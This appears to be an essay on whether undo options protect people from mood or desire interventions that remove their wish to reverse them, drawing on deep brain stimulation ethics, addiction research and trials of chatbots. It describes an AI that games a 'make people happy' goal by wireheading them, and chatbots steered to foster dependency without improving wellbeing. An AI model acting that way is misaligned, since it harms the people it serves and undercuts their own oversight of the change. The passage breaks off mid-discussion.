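# Reversibility requirements for interventions that remove the wish to reverse them

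## The ability to undo a change and the wish to undo it

Risky interventions are often allowed on the condition that someone can undo them. Doctors and ethicists cite reversibility as a reason to prefer one brain procedure to another, and software engineers build it into tools that change files and databases. People who rely on this condition assume, but seldom state, that a person left worse off by a change will want to undo it. Some changes to mood or desire weaken that wish. Addiction is the familiar example, and elation from electrical stimulation of the brain may be another. In such cases, a reliable way to undo the change can fail to protect the person because they don't want to use it.

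Mara, an invented example used throughout, is a healthy adult who worries a lot and has spells of low mood. Her AI assistant offers her a setting that ends both. (It doesn't matter whether it works by implant, drug or something else.) The assistant truthfully tells her what the setting does, and that she can switch it off at any time and have her old mood back the same day. She agrees. The setting works as described and nobody hides the switch, but she never wants to turn it off.

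Mara still has the *ability to undo* the change, meaning that the earlier state can return and someone controls when. But she has lost the *motive to undo* it, which is a wish to restore the earlier state, held by someone able to act on that wish. A *self-entrenching intervention* is a change to mood or desire that weakens the motive to undo that change.

### Wireheading, and why an undo switch looks like the answer

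Mara's setting seems to belong to a family of cases that writers on AI call *wireheading*, which means raising pleasure or reward directly, bypassing what it normally responds to. According to AISafety.info's *What is "wireheading"?*, the term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains could press a button to stimulate their own pleasure centres, and some pressed it until they died of hunger or thirst. The Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* entry also uses the word more broadly, for any method that maximises a good feeling while failing to deliver what people value, a definition that covers cocaine, heroin, cigarettes and gambling.

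The worry about AI is that a machine told to make people happy would do so in the easiest way, by stimulating their pleasure centres directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked through a series of such instructions in 2014, summarised in a commentary on the website of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. If the AI is told to make people smile, it paralyses their faces into smiles. If it is forbidden to interfere with the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If it is told to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes into their pleasure centres and leaves them running.

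Each repair in that series is an attempt to specify more exactly what people want, and each leaves a gap. A reversibility requirement is attractive because the designers do not have to list everything a good life contains, so long as the person living it can tell them to stop.

Similar thinking already shapes guidance for working AI systems. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists the reversibility of a harm among the things Claude should weigh. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an assistant that finds instructions buried in pasted text should, if possible, ask the user before carrying out any that could have irreversible side effects. *Learning to Undo* (2025) provides limited experimental support. Its experiments gave a program that learns by trial and error a way to roll back its moves, and catastrophic failures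 and illegal actions fell by more than 99 per cent in two benchmark environments.

Reversibility works best as a safeguard in software. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from a small firm in Singapore, sorts the actions of AI agents by how far anyone can undo them. According to the preprint, exact restoration is possible only if there is a full record of the prior state, some party can already write that state back without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. These conditions don't cover whether that party will want to restore the prior state. Files don't need such a condition, because damaging a document doesn't make its owner think better of it. Changing a person's mood setting, however, also changes the person who must judge the result.

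Some would deny that Mara's setting is wireheading. Pearce (2026), in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, argues for abolishing suffering by biotechnology and distinguishes driving the reward system directly from raising a person's baseline mood, which he thinks critics confuse. He also reprints a remark from the Dalai Lama, who told a neuroscience congress in 2005 that he would be the first patient for a riskless electrode that freed him from negative emotions and left his intelligence and critical mind intact. That is very nearly Mara's offer, and a sensible person could accept it. But Pearce's distinction does not remove the difficulty. Part of what is wrong with the rat, he writes, is that it cannot reflect or choose to stop. Mara can reflect and is free to stop, but she would have no wish to, whether her setting counts as wireheading or as a higher baseline mood.

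### Pugh's two senses of "reversible"

A dispute in medical ethics over deep brain stimulation supplies a more exact vocabulary. In this treatment, surgeons implant electrodes that pass a current into a chosen part of the brain. It is widely used for Parkinson's disease and experimentally for depression and other psychiatric disorders. The alternative is a lesion, in which the surgeon destroys a small area of brain tissue. Supporters of stimulation often prefer it because they consider it reversible. Critics, among them Devan Stahl and colleagues, replied that it is not, and that the law should treat its psychiatric uses like other psychosurgery. The ethicist Jonathan Pugh defended a qualified version of the supporters' claim in *No going back?* (2019), which begins by asking what "reversible" means.

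*Reversibility simpliciter*, the weaker sense, means only that a change is not permanent. On Pugh's definition, a change from state S1 to state S2 at time *t* is permanent if and only if, after *t*, S2 obtains and there is no going back to S1. *Full-blooded reversibility* also requires that someone be able to determine, at least to some extent, whether and when each state obtains. It therefore implies reversibility simpliciter, but not vice versa.

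The common cold is reversible simpliciter because it goes away, but the sufferer has little say over when. In a plainer version of the argument, written for a blog, Pugh imagines a friend comforting someone with a cold by saying that its effects are entirely reversible. The patient may reasonably ask the friend to reverse them now, and the friend would have to admit that the immune system must finish its work first.

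Pugh also points out that a single intervention has many effects, some of which may be reversible while others are not. Relief from the symptoms of a movement disorder can end soon after stimulation stops, but inserting the electrodes can leave scar tissue. Two patients who received stimulation for chronic pain developed epilepsy. One research group has suggested that the brain may reorganise after more than four and a half years of stimulation, so that some of the benefit persists with the device off. The reversibility of a whole procedure is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how many of its effects are reversible and how much those effects matter. Pugh compares minor surgery with amputation, which both have permanent effects, although a scar is much less serious than the loss of a limb.

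### Where the safeguard fails

Mara's setting does better on these tests than any real treatment is likely to. The change is not permanent, because her old mood returns when the setting is off, and she controls whether and when that happens. If we consider each effect separately, as Pugh recommends, and stipulate that every one fades completely, then they are all reversible in the full-blooded sense.

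The safeguard still fails. For the switch to protect Mara, five things must happen in order: the change turns out badly, she notices, she comes to want the old state back, she acts, and the old state returns. Pugh's two tests concern the last steps, but Mara's setting interrupts the sequence earlier. Suppose that in the second year she drifts out of touch with her sister. The old Mara would have lain awake over this and, if she had suspected the setting, used the switch. With the setting on, she knows the same facts, but they do not trouble her.

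The setting may not harm Mara. The sister may have been hard work, and the nights awake may never have done either of them any good. But Mara would leave the switch alone whether or not the setting harmed her, so the switch wouldn't protect her if it did.

Pugh's advice to consider each effect separately helps to locate the fault. One effect of the setting is that Mara loses the wish to end it. This effect is reversible like the others, because if her old mood returned, she would care about things as she did before. But only Mara can turn the setting off, and while it is on she has no wish to do so.

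Pugh rests the moral value of reversibility more on autonomy than on well-being. He concedes that a permanent cure would be better for well-being than an equally effective treatment that a patient must keep renewing. His argument from autonomy is that a patient under stimulation can learn how it affects her and repeatedly decide whether to continue. If she develops a side effect that would have led her to refuse the treatment had she foreseen it, she can act on her preference to be rid of it. (He also argues that a reversible treatment lets her sample an experience she could not have imagined, which is relevant to trial periods.) The argument about side effects seems right for most of them, since a patient with slurred speech, for example, goes on disliking it. But it assumes that the preference outlasts the treatment, and Mara no longer has that preference.

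### Four questions

A claim that some change is reversible therefore needs a longer examination than "permanent or not" and "under control or not". Four questions cover it:

1. Can anyone restore the earlier state?
2. Who controls the switch?
3. Will anyone be moved to use it?
4. What does going back cost?

The questions about restoration and control restate Pugh's two senses of reversibility, and those about motive and the burden of reversal add to his account. Pugh observes that treatment may change the very values on which a patient bases decisions, and he discusses a man with Parkinson's disease for whom stopping stimulation meant severe disability. But he does not use either point to test whether a change is reversible.

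| | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Who controls the switch? | Will anyone be moved to use it? | What does going back cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical lesion | No, the tissue is gone | Nobody | Perhaps, to no purpose | Does not arise |
| Common cold | Yes, it passes | Nobody | Almost everyone would be | Nothing |
| Deep brain stimulation | For many effects, though not for scarring | The patient and the clinical team | Usually, with exceptions | Symptoms return; removing the device takes another operation |
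| Opioid habit | Largely, with time | The user, though craving weakens the control | Often, against a strong contrary desire | Withdrawal, then a long risk of relapse |
| Mara's setting | Yes, completely | Mara, at any moment | Not Mara, while it is on | Her worry and low mood return |

The lesion and the cold already fail on control, and nobody thinks either can be undone at will. Comparing the opioid habit with Mara's setting is more instructive. Many people with a habit want to stop but find it too difficult, or give in to craving despite that wish. Mara would find it only moderately difficult to return, but she has no wish to. The two cases look alike to an observer who sees only that both continue, but they call for different remedies. Medication that eases withdrawal helps a person who wants to quit, whereas making Mara's return more comfortable would do nothing because she is not trying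 to return.

The harm that reversal would cause also needs its own column, because it can grow even while the switch still works perfectly. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, writing back a saved copy restored the original text exactly, but it also destroyed another person's work if they had edited the file in the meantime. Similarly, after five years with the setting on, Mara may have taken a job or made friendships that suit a woman who does not worry, and she would still have them when her old mood returned.

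The question about motive is whether *anyone* will want to undo the change, not just Mara. Her sister, her doctor or the assistant could hold a second switch, and their judgement has not changed as hers has. But whoever pressed it would be overruling an adult who objects, and whether they may do so depends partly on a legal standard.

### Decision-making capacity, baseline and endorsement

*Decision-making capacity* is the legal and clinical standard of being able to understand, retain and weigh information and to communicate a choice. In England and Wales, section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats a person who cannot do any one of these things as unable to make the decision in question. Understanding an explanation in simple language is enough, and remembering it only briefly may be enough too. Procedures Online's *Case law and the process of assessing mental capacity* explains that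 assessors must presume capacity until someone establishes the contrary. The Act also refers to an impairment or disturbance in the functioning of the mind or brain. The standard applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so a person may lack capacity for one choice and have it for others. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* guidance adds that the lack can be temporary.

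Mara would very probably pass. She can explain what the setting does, remembers life without it, can give the reasons on both sides, and says clearly that she wants to leave it on. The information relevant to a decision includes the foreseeable consequences of not making it, and she understands that the setting stays on for as long as she does not decide. The doubtful step, if there is one, is weighing. An assessor might ask whether Mara really weighs the distance from her sister when she can describe it accurately but feels nothing about it. This is a fair question, but it would be odd to answer that calm people cannot weigh things, when frightened people often do it worse. The four abilities concern how she handles information, not where her wishes came from.

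The *baseline* is the person's state before the intervention, or the nearest state to it that she can still reach. The definition includes the nearest reachable state because nobody returns all the way. After any procedure, it is permanently true that the patient has had it. Pugh sets this fact aside as trivial, though he allows that such facts may affect which states she can return to. It is less trivial in Mara's case, because if she switches off after three years, she will be a worrier who remembers three years without worry. Calling a state the baseline does not mean that it is desirable. Mara's includes her low moods, and for someone with severe depression the baseline is the state to escape.

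*Endorsement* is approval of one's changed state that is not merely a product of the change. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes writes that he prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and would not mind coming to prefer strawberry, but would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. He makes both judgements before any change. If he did stop loving his children, he might then be content, but his contentment would not be evidence that the change was acceptable, because the change would have produced it.

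Anthropic already applies a notion of this kind in AI design. It wants Claude to accept a user's reliance on it only in forms that the person "would endorse on reflection". That is a sensible standard for ordinary reliance, such as asking for a piece of code without wanting to learn to write it. For a self-entrenching intervention, however, the standard doesn't specify whether the person reflects before or after the intervention takes effect. Mara can think about the setting for a week while it is on and then approve of it. If she had foreseen the distance from her sister before she agreed, she might also have approved, or she might have refused.

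The word "merely" keeps the definition from being too demanding. A man whose back pain has gone approves of his treatment because it relieved the pain. His approval is a product of the change, but it isn't suspect, because he would complain if the treatment also left him unable to use his legs. Mara's approval is suspect to the extent that it would survive a comparable loss, though she may still have decision-making capacity.

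## How an intervention can remove the wish to stop it

Mara doesn't want her old mood back because nothing troubles her enough to make her reconsider the setting. An intervention can also remove the wish to undo it in other ways. We can distinguish at least four routes by what the person could still say about the switch if asked.

In *craving*, the intervention creates a drive for more of itself. If Mara's setting worked this way, she might resolve every Sunday to switch it off and leave it on every Monday. Her setting actually works through *contentment*, which leaves her with no dissatisfaction to prompt a review. With *altered judgement*, she would review the setting, but with changed insight or values. She may fail to notice the distance from her sister, or she may notice it but have come to think that sisters matter less than she once thought. With *fear of the earlier state*, she could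 see a case for switching off but would dread her old nights too much to try it, perhaps more than she did when she had nothing better to compare them with.

The routes can overlap. A heroin user may crave the drug, underestimate what it is doing to him and fear withdrawal, all at once. But the routes affect the wish to undo the intervention differently. Craving often leaves the wish intact but makes it hard to act on. Fear creates a stronger opposing wish. Contentment and changed values can remove the wish entirely.

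### What a capacity assessment would detect

Contentment and changed values need not affect any of the abilities that make up decision-making capacity, so Mara would very probably pass an assessment. A woman who knows how seldom she sees her sister, and gives it little weight, has still considered it. An assessor who failed her for that would be judging her priorities instead of her ability to decide.

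Lost insight, by contrast, can put capacity in real doubt. If Mara sincerely denied that she and her sister had drifted apart, despite a year of unanswered messages on her phone, she would be unable to use a fact that bears on the decision. Fear usually leaves capacity intact, because dread of a bad state is a reason to avoid it, and it may be an excellent reason for someone with a history of severe depression. Capacity fails only if the dread is so strong that she cannot even consider being without the intervention.

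Craving is harder to classify because it comes and goes. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe a "motivational compulsion", an urge that a person may resist many times but that can eventually prevail by distorting the choice itself. Someone might therefore weigh a decision about a drug well in a clinic and badly an hour later with the drug in view. Since the law tests capacity for one decision at one time, an assessor could be right to find that he has capacity in the clinic and lacks it an hour later. Robinson and Berridge also allow that repeated use of stimulant drugs may impair the frontal cortex, and with it a person's judgement of future consequences. But Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, points out that it remains unclear whether such impairments help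 to cause addiction or merely follow from taking drugs.

A capacity assessment has a fair chance of detecting lost insight and some chance of detecting craving. It will usually miss contentment and changed values, even though these remove the wish to reverse the intervention most completely.

### Wanting and liking

Researchers know most about craving. When Robinson and Berridge first published their theory in 1993, the usual explanation of addiction fitted some facts badly. The explanation was that people take drugs at first for pleasure and later to escape withdrawal, but nicotine gives no strong pleasure, cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, and people sometimes relapse months or years after completing detoxification.

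Their alternative depends on what dopamine, a chemical messenger, does in the brain. The *mesolimbic* dopamine system carries it from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and related structures. This system responds to food, sex and drugs, and in the 1980s most researchers thought its activity produced the pleasure of these things.

To test that idea, the experimenters needed a measure of pleasure other than how hard an animal would work for a reward, since effort could reflect motivation alone. They used facial reactions to taste. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. If dopamine produced the pleasure, drugs that block it should have reduced rats' lip-licking at sweet tastes, but they did not. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant areas never ate or drank voluntarily, but they showed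 normal signs of enjoying a sweet solution when the experimenters put it into their mouths. They could also be trained to find the same taste disgusting. When the experimenters stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued and ate more food without showing more enjoyment of it.

Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine mediates *wanting* but not *liking*. By wanting they mean *incentive salience*, which is narrower than ordinary desire. It is a pull towards a reward, or a cue for it, that need not be conscious. They cite an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless, and often insisted that they had sampled the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. A wish, in the sense relevant to undoing an intervention, is a preference that a person can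 state and give reasons for. Someone can therefore want a drug and wish to stop taking it without contradicting himself.

Evidence from people supports this. When their dopamine is suppressed, people report wanting drugs and other rewards less but liking them just as much. Patients with Parkinson's disease, whose brains are short of dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. Up to 45 per cent of such patients may develop strong new urges when treated with drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and these urges sometimes become compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Some patients also take far more of their dopamine medication than prescribed and visit several neurologists to get it, though they do not necessarily like it more than other patients do.

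In animals, wanting can separate completely from liking. Experimenters stimulated the amygdala, a part of the brain, in rats whenever the rats met a rod that gave painful shocks. The rats repeatedly went back to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it. *Wanting what hurts*, which reports a later experiment in this line, presents the behaviour as a possible model of addiction but cautions that no addicted human has ever received this kind of stimulation. Wanting and liking normally go together, and according to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine. This is a reason not to assume that every strong enthusiasm works like the rats' behaviour, but it offers no reassurance about a drug or an electrode, since both are artificial interference.

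### How the pull grows

*Sensitization* is the growth of a drug's effect with repeated use, the opposite of tolerance. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated and intermittent use makes a vulnerable person's mesolimbic system respond more strongly to the drug. By association, things that regularly accompany the drug, such as a place, a pipe or a vivid mental picture, come to trigger this stronger response. The system over-reacts when one of these cues appears, rather than all day, and the person feels a burst of desire.

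Context can suppress craving. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke. Cues also capture attention and draw people towards them, so drug users sometimes look for pebbles that resemble lumps of the drug. *Alcohol Cues Invigorate Aversion‐Resistant Alcohol Drinking* reports experiments in which alcohol cues invigorated drinking even though quinine had spoiled the taste.

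All of this can happen without liking falling. Robinson and Berridge's theory requires only that wanting grow out of proportion to liking. They accept some of the blame for the impression that liking must fall, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed it declining moderately. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

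Sensitization can last for months or years after the last dose, which complicates the idea of an undo option. Stopping the drug ends the intoxication but not the altered response to cues, so a person in the off-state may feel a pull towards the on-state that she never felt at baseline. But only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and many who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

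### Rival accounts and weak points

Other researchers explain persistent drug use without a growing pull toward the drug. Some say people keep taking it to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but note that people often relapse when they are not in distress. Others say drug use becomes a habit, in which repetition ties a cue directly to an action and the person reaches for the drug without first considering what it is now worth to her. Robinson and Berridge reply that people with addictions must find money, locate a seller and negotiate a purchase, often solving a new problem each day, which they could not do by habit.

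Hogarth also finds the human evidence for habit weak, since most studies have not found drug users more prone to habitual behaviour than other people. Developing the idea of relief, Hogarth argues that people take the drug by deliberate choice, and that bad moods raise its expected value until it temporarily outweighs the goal of abstaining. The matter isn't settled. Ersche (2024) defends the habit theory in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, while *Does compulsion explain addiction?* disputes the strict division between habit and deliberate choice, because the brain areas involved overlap.

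Incentive sensitization also has weak points, mostly in the evidence from people. Hogarth reports that how strongly people react to drug cues does not reliably track how severely dependent they are. Robinson and Berridge cite a meta-analysis in which stronger cue and craving indicators were associated with more than double the odds of later drug use and relapse. Both findings could be true, since craving might predict when someone is likely to use a drug but not how dependent they are. But if cue-triggered wanting is the core of addiction, as the theory holds, we would expect craving to predict both.

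Opioids are another difficulty for the theory, and its originators, Robinson and Berridge, address them in their most recent review, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026). Two brain-scan studies of people who had used heroin for about a decade, and were now taking methadone, found that a dose of an opioid released no extra dopamine. Two others did find a release, but in people who were not dependent on opioids. Robinson and Berridge concede that this literature is scant and somewhat contradictory. They suggest that the negative studies scanned people too soon, 24 hours after their last methadone, when tolerance would still mask sensitization. They add that the scans are insensitive, so a signal change of 8 or 9 per cent may reflect a dopamine increase approaching fivefold. Animal experiments make the explanation about timing plausible,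 but these scans still do not show an enhanced dopamine response in people addicted to opioids, whose addiction the theory has to explain. The review's better human evidence comes from scans of brain activity in opioid users, many of which found that drug cues activate mesolimbic regions. In one study, changes in craving correlated positively with activation in those regions.

Wanting is also hard to measure. Researchers often infer it from how much a person consumes or how hard they will work for a reward. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* warns that such measures mix up the motive with the behaviour, so they are a poor way to test whether the motive causes the behaviour. Researchers can instead ask people how much they want something, but this will miss any wanting that is not conscious.

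### Kirk and colleagues' trials of relationship-seeking AI

In the spring of 2025, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran two randomised trials with 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They tested whether conversation with a chatbot can separate wanting from liking without a drug or electrode.

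Researchers trained a *steering vector* for Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Adding this one makes the replies warmer and more personal, and subtracting it makes them colder and more formal. The researchers multiplied it by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to produce five variants. At the warm end, the model joked, expressed simulated emotion, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in building a relationship. Participants could not easily talk a steered model out of its manner, whereas they might have if it had only been told to be friendly.

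Only one of the trials involved repeated use. Of the 2,028 people who entered it, 1,996 had at least one conversation. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to one variant, and they talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotional lives and half discussed British policy. Some models remembered earlier conversations, but this made little difference to most results. The other 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

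Participants rated how much they liked the model after every conversation, on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm variants 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from boredom with the warm models, whose scores fell by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from people getting used to the cold models, whose scores rose by 0.19 points per session.

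The main measure of wanting was *separation distress*. Each week, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. People with warm models scored about 6 points higher on average than people with cold models, and their distress rose more steeply. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by nearly 6 points compared with those with cold models. Meanwhile, participants' sense that the AI understood them declined, and declined faster with the warmer models.

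Four weeks of this did not discernibly improve psychosocial health. The difference between warm and cold models was zero for emotional health and 0.04 of a standard deviation for social health, with a margin of error that included zero. Warm models lifted people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than cold ones did, but this benefit shrank over the month.

Kirk and colleagues then fitted trends in liking and wanting the AI for each participant. Both rose for 45.2 per cent of participants and fell for 18.1 per cent. Another 13.8 per cent came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0 per cent came to want it more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency formation.

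That last figure needs careful reading because it covers all five variants, including the coldest, and the main analysis counted any upward or downward trend, however slight. Wanting rose for about 68 per cent of participants and liking fell for about 41 per cent. If the two trends had been unrelated, roughly 28 per cent would have shown both by chance. Fewer did, because wanting and liking mostly moved together. The randomised comparison is better evidence. The researchers estimated that one additional person would develop the profile for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, a difference of about four percentage points. When they compared warm models discussing personal matters with cold models discussing policy, they estimated one extra case for every 11 people.

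These effects are small and self-reported, they come from a general population, and the trials did not diagnose anyone with an addiction. Sadness at an ending, which people also feel after a good holiday, is a conscious feeling and quite different from the cue-triggered pull that Robinson and Berridge mean by wanting. The rise in distress came mainly in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access. Because the researchers paid them £12 an hour, plus a bonus for each week completed, we cannot tell from their attendance whether they would have found it hard to stop. In one behavioural measure, participants could spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to their AI, and 44 per cent did, but warm models as a group produced no more goodbyes than cold ones.

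Other evidence on chatbots is mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, which found no significant effect of the type of chatbot or conversation on loneliness or emotional dependence. Those who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, though heavy use may be a result of loneliness as well as a cause. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. Many users also leave. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on users of the companion service Character.AI who were surveyed twice, about a year apart. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 108 had given up chatbots altogether, but nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not reply. *Psychologists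 challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of social robots and chatbots, which found that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

The Kirk trials show that a change in conversational style can make people somewhat more eager to continue without making them better off. If a designer relied on users to leave when the benefit ran out, some of them would have a weaker motive to do so.

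### Why contentment is the harder case

People with addictions often wish to stop. Robinson and Berridge built their theory to explain relapse "despite a sincere desire to quit", and the rival accounts are also compatible with that wish. Someone driven by distress may regret the drug once the distress has passed, and someone with a habit may be annoyed to find a cigarette already in his hand. Other people can also see evidence of craving, such as failed attempts to quit, broken promises and missing money.

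Contentment leaves none of these signs of dependence. Mara has never tried to switch the setting off, so she has no failed attempts to report. If her doctor offers to help her stop, she will truthfully say that she doesn't need help. She can go for days without thinking about the setting, so a questionnaire about craving would show none. She would not fall into the dependency group in Kirk and colleagues' trials either, because she likes her state as much as ever and feels no growing pull towards it.

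Mara has lost a source of information. Her sleepless nights were unpleasant, but she learned from them that something needed her attention. Even people with ordinary moods can miss a harm that builds up slowly while everything seems to be working. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people. People with that kind of loneliness have little reason to suspect a tool that does its job well, but they can at least feel lonely. Mara could become lonelier by any outside measure without being bothered by it.

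In many cases, contentment is a sign that the intervention succeeded, as it is for the man cured of back pain. Contentment, like approval, is suspect only to the extent that it would persist if things went badly. A different setting might end Mara's general worry but still let her grieve over her sister, and she would then still have a motive to undo the intervention when she needed to. But asking her will not reveal which setting she has, because she will give the same cheerful answer with either as long as her life goes well.

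## Why returning to the earlier state can itself do harm

Mara can have her old mood back the same day, and only the worry and low spells she started with come back with it. Real interventions are often harder to reverse. People who stop a drug or lose a source of comfort may feel worse for a while than they did before they began, and some feel worse for a long time. Someone who would like her old state back may then reasonably decide that returning would do her too much harm.

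### Opponent processes

Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, describe an imaginary woman who finds a lump in her breast. Her terror settles into steady anxiety over a few hours. When a doctor tells her that the lump is harmless, she is euphoric for some hours before returning to normal. Pleasures follow the same course with the feelings reversed, so an unpleasant feeling comes after the pleasant one stops.

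Their theory explains this with two processes. A stimulus sets off a primary reaction, *a*, which rises quickly and ends soon after the stimulus does. The primary reaction sets off an *opponent process*, *b*, which has the opposite emotional quality and is slow to build up and slow to fade. What the person feels is the difference between them:

felt state = *a* − *b*

At first *b* is close to zero, so the feeling is at its strongest. As *b* builds, the feeling settles at a lower level. When the stimulus stops, *a* disappears and only *b* remains, so the person feels the opposite of what the stimulus made her feel until *b* fades too.

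Solomon and Corbit add that repetition hardly affects *a* but strengthens *b*, which starts sooner, grows larger and takes longer to fade. Disuse slowly weakens *b* again.

Suppose a drug produces a primary reaction of 10, on a scale where 0 is the person's ordinary mood. Early on *b* is 2, so she feels 8 while taking the drug and −2 just after stopping. After months of use *b* has grown to 8, so she feels only 2 while taking it and −8 just after stopping. The difference between taking the drug and having just stopped is 10 points in both cases. At first most of that difference is a gain over her ordinary mood, but later most of it is a drop that she avoids by continuing. She therefore has as much reason as before to take the next dose, even though the drug now raises her mood above its ordinary level by only a quarter as much.

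The clearest measurements behind the theory come from dogs given electric shocks. The first shocks raised some dogs' heart rates by 150 beats a minute. When a shock ended, the rate often fell to 20 or 30 beats below normal and recovered within a minute. After several sessions, the shocks barely raised the rate, but the fall afterwards sometimes exceeded 50 beats and recovery took two to five minutes.

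Evidence about human feelings is weaker. Solomon and Corbit rely on descriptions of opiate users and parachutists. The opiate users' early euphoria gives way to feeling normal on the drug and dreadful without it. The parachutists are stunned after their first jumps but exhilarated after later ones. Solomon's follow-up article, *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (1980), describes an experiment in which several sleeping newborns were given a bottle for one minute and cried for several minutes after it was removed. He calls the experiment brief and incomplete, and it tested only whether an opposite reaction follows, not whether that reaction grows with repetition. Exercise has fitted the theory poorly, since people's mood can be better than usual both during and after a workout. The theory describes tolerance and withdrawal well for some drugs, but it doesn't justify assuming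 that every pleasure builds up an equally strong unpleasant reaction.

### When the set point moves

In the basic theory, *b* eventually fades and the person returns to her ordinary mood. The neuroscientists George Koob and Michel Le Moal proposed that in addiction she may not, because repeated drug use can change her *set point*, the level of mood to which she returns when nothing in particular is acting on her. A thermostat set to 20 degrees brings a room back to that temperature after someone opens a window, but drug use can change the setting itself. This process is known as *allostasis*, or stability through change. According to *The dark side of emotion*, the brain's reward systems become less responsive, its stress systems become more active, and the earlier balance between them does not return. *Neuroplasticity of the extended amygdala in opioid withdrawal and prolonged opioid abstinence*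 adds that the body uses past experience to adjust to disturbances in advance, as well as correcting them as they arise.

To include this in the example, we can suppose that the set point has fallen by 3. All the figures are invented and are measured from the person's mood before she first took the drug.

| | While taking the drug | Just after stopping | Once *b* has faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early use (*b* = 2) | 8 | −2 | 0 |
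| Later use (*b* = 8) | 2 | −8 | 0 |
| Later use, set point 3 lower | −1 | −11 | −3 |

A person in the last row feels worse on the drug than she did before she took it. If she stopped, she would feel far worse still, and even after a long wait she would not fully return to her earlier state, however firmly she controls the supply.

A very slow counter-reaction would look much the same for months or years. *Cognitive neurodynamics of affective disorders* presents a mathematical model in which *b* has two parts, a short-lived one that resembles withdrawal and a slower one that accumulates when each exposure arrives before the person has recovered from the last, so that mood drifts downwards. The researchers used addiction to check that the model could reproduce a pattern they already accepted, so its success illustrates the idea but does not test it.

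*Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* likewise presents the part about stress systems as a hypothesis. Direct evidence of a moved set point in humans is hard to get, because researchers would have to measure people's mood before their first dose and for years after their last. They would also have to allow for the fact that people who became addicted may have been unhappier to begin with, or may have lost jobs and marriages while using. Many young drug users later stop on their own, which shows that a return is often possible, but not what mood they return to.

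### Stopping antidepressants

Henssler and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms*, estimated how often stopping an antidepressant causes symptoms. They combined 79 studies in which 16,532 people stopped an antidepressant and 4,470 stopped a placebo. At least one discontinuation symptom occurred in 31 per cent of people who stopped a drug and 17 per cent of those who stopped a placebo. The placebo group had no active ingredient to withdraw from, but they may have expected symptoms, or noticed headaches and bad nights that they would have had anyway. In the randomised trials, the difference between drug and placebo was 8 percentage points. Severe symptoms affected 2.8 per cent of people after a drug and 0.6 per cent after a placebo.

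*Incidence and nature of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Kalfas, Tsapekos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 randomised trials with 17,828 participants. People who stopped had on average one more symptom, from a list of 43, than people who continued or were on placebo, according to Rey's summary for Imperial College London, *Results from largest review of its kind on antidepressant withdrawal symptoms*. The cut-off for a clinically important syndrome is four symptoms. The effects of stopping differed widely between drugs. About 20 per cent of people who came off venlafaxine felt dizzy, against 1.8 per cent on placebo, while stopping agomelatine caused no extra symptoms.

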